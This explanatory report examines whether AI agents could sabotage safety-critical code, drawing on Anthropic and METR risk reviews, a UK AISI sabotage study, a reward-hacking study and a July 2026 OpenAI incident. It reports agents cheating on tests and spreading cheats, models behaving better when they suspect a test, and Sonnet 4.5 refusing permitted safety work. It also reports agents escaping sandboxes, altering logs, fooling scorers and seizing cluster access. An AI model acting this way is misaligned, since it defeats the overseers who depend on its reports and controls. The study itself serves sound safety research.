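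Google DeepMind faces a similar problem in mathematics, where some work can't yet be written in a formal language that a computer can check. Its system Aletheia uses a second component to check proofs written in ordinary language and send back any flaws it finds. In one challenge, Aletheia had the best result, solving six of ten unpublished research problems in a week. This approach covers more kinds of work than formal proof, but the language model doing the checking can also be wrong.

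For decisions that can't be tested or proved, companies still need people who understand the code. They can use those people better by giving each critical file a named owner who must approve every change to it. If a company merges 1,000 changes a day and 2% of them affect reward functions, safety tests or monitors, the owners have 20 changes to read instead of 1,000. They will have time to read each one carefully, and will know the code well enough to notice what is missing.

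Requiring an owner's approval slows down work on critical files, and a team has to wait if the only owner is on holiday. The list of critical files will also never be complete. A reward function may depend on a general-purpose program for reading text, and a change to that program can alter the rewards without changing any file on the list. Agents could help by tracing which programs the critical files depend on, but someone would have to check that work too.

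Code owners would be most valuable for the software that companies use to monitor their agents, because a fault there can hide other faults, whether an agent introduced it by mistake or on purpose. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI published an incident report on 20 October 2026 about two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

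## Whether agents could sabotage safety-critical code

Sabotage means an AI deliberately damaging its assigned work while appearing to do it properly. It matters most in safety-critical code, such as reward functions, safety tests, monitors and access controls, because a failure there could hide or cause dangerous behaviour in a model. A weakened safeguard looks the same in the code whether the agent weakened it deliberately or by mistake.

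Tests and incidents up to late 2026 provide many examples of agents breaking rules to finish a task, but little evidence of agents trying to harm the company running them. But an agent that is only trying to pass a test can still break safety code, and rare sabotage would be very hard to rule out.

### Telling sabotage from error

The reward function that awarded points for blank answers could be the work of an agent that forgot about the proof problems or of one that was trying to make the next model reason badly. A reviewer cannot tell which from the code alone. The agent's written reasoning might help, if it is complete and honest.

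A pattern across many changes might also help reveal sabotage, but it can mislead. Suppose agents make 100 innocent errors in safety tests, 50 that make a model look safer than it is and 50 that make it look more dangerous. Researchers check disappointing results most closely, so they find 40 of the errors that make the model look more dangerous but only 20 of the others. Of the 40 errors left, 30 make the model look safer than it is. Someone who examined only those 40 might suspect sabotage where there was none.

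The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has looked directly for sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI grader flagged a small share of test runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged runs and judged all of those to be false alarms, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. The team's best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the task, but it couldn't completely rule out that some of the behaviour was attempted sabotage.

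Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a wider definition that partly avoids the problem. The definition includes tampering that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, for example by altering the results of safety research, even if the model does so inadvertently. That makes sense for a risk assessment, since a broken safety test misleads people whatever the cause. Intent still matters for what the company should do next. It can respond to a mistake by fixing the code and improving its tests, but after deliberate sabotage it would have to distrust everything else the model had written.

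### How the damage could reach later models

Suppose a company sends a new model 500 dangerous requests and the model gives harmful answers to 25 of them. The company would probably hold the model back. But if a damaged scoring program misses 20 of those answers, the company counts only five and may release the model.

A monitor watches agents while they work, so damage to it lasts until someone notices. In the meantime, staff see few alarms and may conclude that the agents are behaving well. They may then give the agents more access, which makes the missing alarms more dangerous.

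Damage to a reward function changes the model trained with it, so correcting the code afterwards doesn't repair the model. If nobody notices, the model may help build its successor. Anthropic uses Claude to generate data as well as to write code, so a flaw in one model could affect the training of the next.

Anthropic examined eight ways sabotage could lead to a later catastrophe. In one, a model damages its successors' training data. In another, it leaves weaknesses in code that a later, misaligned model could exploit. A third is a general drop in the quality of a model's safety research. Small distortions in that research could add up until the company trusted a safeguard that didn't work, even if no single result was badly wrong.

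### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

Anthropic first assessed sabotage risk in a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which it described as practice for possible future obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially ones that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, and that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks. Anthropic also argued that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

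By February 2026 the first part had become much weaker. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. The new report still cited limits on the model's abilities, but it relied more on evidence about the model's goals and on the company's safeguards.

It made four main claims. METR assessed each of them in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published that March:

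| Anthropic's claim | METR's view |
|---|---|
| A model trained with its current methods is relatively unlikely to have consistent dangerous goals | Mostly agrees |
| Its assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards | Agrees |

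A model with consistent dangerous goals would pursue the same harmful aim across many kinds of work and try to hide it. Anthropic argued that people had used its earlier models widely enough that they would have noticed warning signs of this, and that Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 score reinforcement learning tasks from 0 to 100 on how far each might encourage a model to seek power or influence, and no task scored above 18. When Anthropic's researchers tried to create misaligned models, small changes to the usual training did not readily produce a consistent or subtle saboteur.

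Anthropic considers its evidence weaker for a model that has a dangerous goal only in certain narrow situations, because the result depends on which situations it tested. For these cases, it relies more on monitoring and security controls. Tests and safeguards together are stronger than any one of them alone, but several could weaken at once, because a more capable model could be better both at hiding its goals from tests and at working around safeguards.

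METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in both years, but in 2026 it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic uses its frontier models internally before it releases them, so a new model could be working on safety-critical code before there is any evidence from public use.

METR also objected to Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey as evidence of Opus 4.6's limits, an objection it repeated in May. Of the 16 employees surveyed, three at first said the model could probably be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said this was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Anthropic had also argued that sabotaged training data would struggle to compete with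 ordinary training on clean data. METR replied that Anthropic hadn't explained why, and that the claim wasn't obviously true.

METR's own tests added to its doubts. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated on tasks used to measure the model's abilities, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although METR hadn't checked the two models in the same way. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. It also often justified incomplete solutions, for example by reasoning that a problem was "unlikely to affect core functionality". METR considered the misbehaviour it knew of far less serious than a consistent dangerous goal. But Anthropic's assessment had missed some of that misbehaviour, so it could have missed other problems too.

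### Models that suspect a test

METR's biggest worry about Anthropic's evidence is that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. Passing the test would then be poor evidence of how the model behaves when doing real work.

In 2025, METR thought Opus 4 might recognise tests without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Training could also have taught the model not to write down problematic reasoning. Anthropic initially told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found the pressure might not have been negligible.

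Anthropic argued in 2026 that it reduced these risks by generating new test scenarios for each run and adapting them to surprising behaviour. METR still expected models to recognise such scenarios as artificial, and recommended that Anthropic measure how often this happens and whether it changes what the models do.

In its study, the UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, while a copy of Sonnet 4.5 played the human colleagues and made up the results of the assistant's commands. The assistant had to help change, improve or monitor an AI model, sometimes itself. For example, it might write training data to make the model less inclined to preserve itself. Every task gave the assistant a chance to do a bad job on purpose, but the team found no confirmed sabotage by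 any of the four models.

To check how realistic its simulation was, the institute ran ordinary tasks from its own staff's coding sessions through it, then showed models one real and one simulated record and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests. Without being asked, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it could reason first. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. The true rates could be higher, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

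The results still have some value. When Souly and colleagues asked the models to identify tests, the models often cited the sensitive, high-stakes nature of the work. If high stakes alone make a model suspect that it is being tested, it will also suspect this during real high-stakes work, and may behave just as well there. This argument holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones.

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did often refuse to help, particularly with research meant to reduce a model's autonomy. An open refusal isn't sabotage, because the researchers know that the work hasn't been done, but it can slow down safety research more than other research. Sonnet 4.5 even refused some of the institute's real work, including a simple formatting job that involved descriptions of the test scenarios. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused such requests much less often. All the models in the study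 are now old, so its results are only weak direct evidence about the agents that write the companies' code today.

### From cheating to damage

A model might also damage safety code without any long-term goal. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study in which a model that had learned to cheat during training also damaged code for safety research. The company later wrote that the model misbehaved inconsistently across settings, and that a general tendency to misbehave described it better than a consistent goal.

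The study shows that habits from ordinary coding tasks can carry over to safety work. It doesn't show how often this happens in released models, because the researchers set out to produce a misaligned one. Anthropic said it had since adopted a countermeasure from the study in its riskiest training, along with tools that help researchers find tasks that reward the wrong behavior.

Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code designed to pass the faulty test, so agents that did this were cheating. They could instead submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

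When agents worked alone on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

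The results varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. These differences may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Cheating also didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

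These agents cheated to get their work accepted, not to sabotage it. In safety-critical code, the same cheating could still produce a monitor that passes all its tests but doesn't work.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of isolated test environments and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI never intended to release.

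The agents were taking a hacking test in which they had to exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for a way to cheat.

OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used their message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to find out how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test had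 no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face couldn't have improved their scores.

Agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. In the cases METR examined, the agents' stated reasoning was always about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, wrote that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The agents later attacked OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. In an earlier attack, an agent had replaced a trusted program used in the company's tests with its own, though OpenAI found no evidence that any test had run the replacement. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tasks. METR's investigation covered only events up to 13 July, so it provides no independent evidence about the motives behind the 19 July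 attack.

This looks much more like pursuing a task by forbidden means than like hostility towards OpenAI. Many agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face went beyond their task, so confusion doesn't fully explain it. Some refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical", but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in.

What a company can do depends on why an agent breaks rules. An agent that does so because its task is impossible may stop if training rewards it for reporting the problem, and OpenAI is now expanding this kind of training. That wouldn't be enough for an agent that wanted to do harm, because it would have a reason to look for opportunities in every task. The distinction isn't always clear, however. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful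 to the group. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded increasingly complex cheating.

The agents' lack of hostility is only partly reassuring for safety-critical code. The scorer they tried to fool does the same job as a reward function or safety test. An agent that treats such code as an obstacle to its task may damage it regardless of its purpose.

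OpenAI staff also missed early signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI hadn't applied its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

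OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, so the incident overstates how likely the same models are to misbehave in ordinary use. In a later test, ChatGPT's normal software and instructions reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident. Outside testers also found gaps in the company's internal monitoring in 2026, which it has since expanded.

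### What a thousand clean tests can show

None of this measures how often agents sabotage code in their everyday work. The rate could be zero, but tests can only set an upper limit on it, and setting a very low limit requires many tests.

Suppose a model sabotages a fraction p of its tasks. The chance that it behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests is:

(1 − p)^1,000

If an agent sabotages code 0.3% of the time, the chance of seeing no sabotage in 1,000 tests is about 5%. After 1,000 clean tests, a company can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. This follows the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after n tests with no sabotage.

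If the company's agents make 5,000 changes to safety-critical code each month, 15 of those changes would be sabotage at a rate of 0.3%, the worst case consistent with the tests. If reviewers and monitors caught 90% of them, 1.5 a month would get through, or 18 a year.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the rate | Sabotaged changes a month | Undetected if the company catches 90% | Undetected if it catches 99% |
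|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |

To get the limit down to one undetected case a year while catching 90%, the company would need 18,000 clean tests.

The top row probably overstates the risk, because at 15 attempts a month the company would almost certainly catch one within weeks. It could then stop using the model and check its earlier work, so undetected cases wouldn't pile up for a year. But someone has to recognise the attempt as sabotage. If the reviewer mistakes it for an ordinary bug, the agent fixes it and keeps working.

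The calculation also assumes that the tests detect every case of sabotage. If they detect only half, the upper limit doubles to 0.6%, and three cases a month could get through. The 90% detection rate may also be optimistic, because in early 2026 Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code covered only about 10% of use, although the company monitored proposed code changes separately. METR recommended raising coverage to nearly 100%. It also pointed out that Anthropic had never said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour would count against its conclusion that the model had no dangerous goals.

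The assumption of independence is even less realistic. A company might reach 1,000 tests by running 20 scenarios 50 times each. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, this is closer to 20 tests than to 1,000, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 14%.

The 5,000 changes aren't independent either. If 500 engineers made ten changes each, one disloyal engineer could sabotage only ten, but when one model makes all 5,000, every change comes from a system with the same flaws. An average of 15 sabotaged changes a month could mean 15 every month. It could also mean 19 months of good behaviour that give no warning of 300 sabotaged changes in the twentieth, when a new project triggers a flaw that the tests didn't cover.

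Agents that read each other's work are even less independent. In one of Vaid's experiments, only 2 of 314 agents in large teams cheated when the shared record was empty. A company that tested agents only with an empty record would have had little idea that most of them might cheat after seeing an accepted example of cheating.

Several reviewers can also miss the same error. A 90% detection rate is an average over many kinds of error, so an AI reviewer with the same blind spot as the agent that wrote the code could miss all 300 changes in that twentieth month. METR therefore advised Anthropic to use several different models for important reviews and to have people check the models' judgements.
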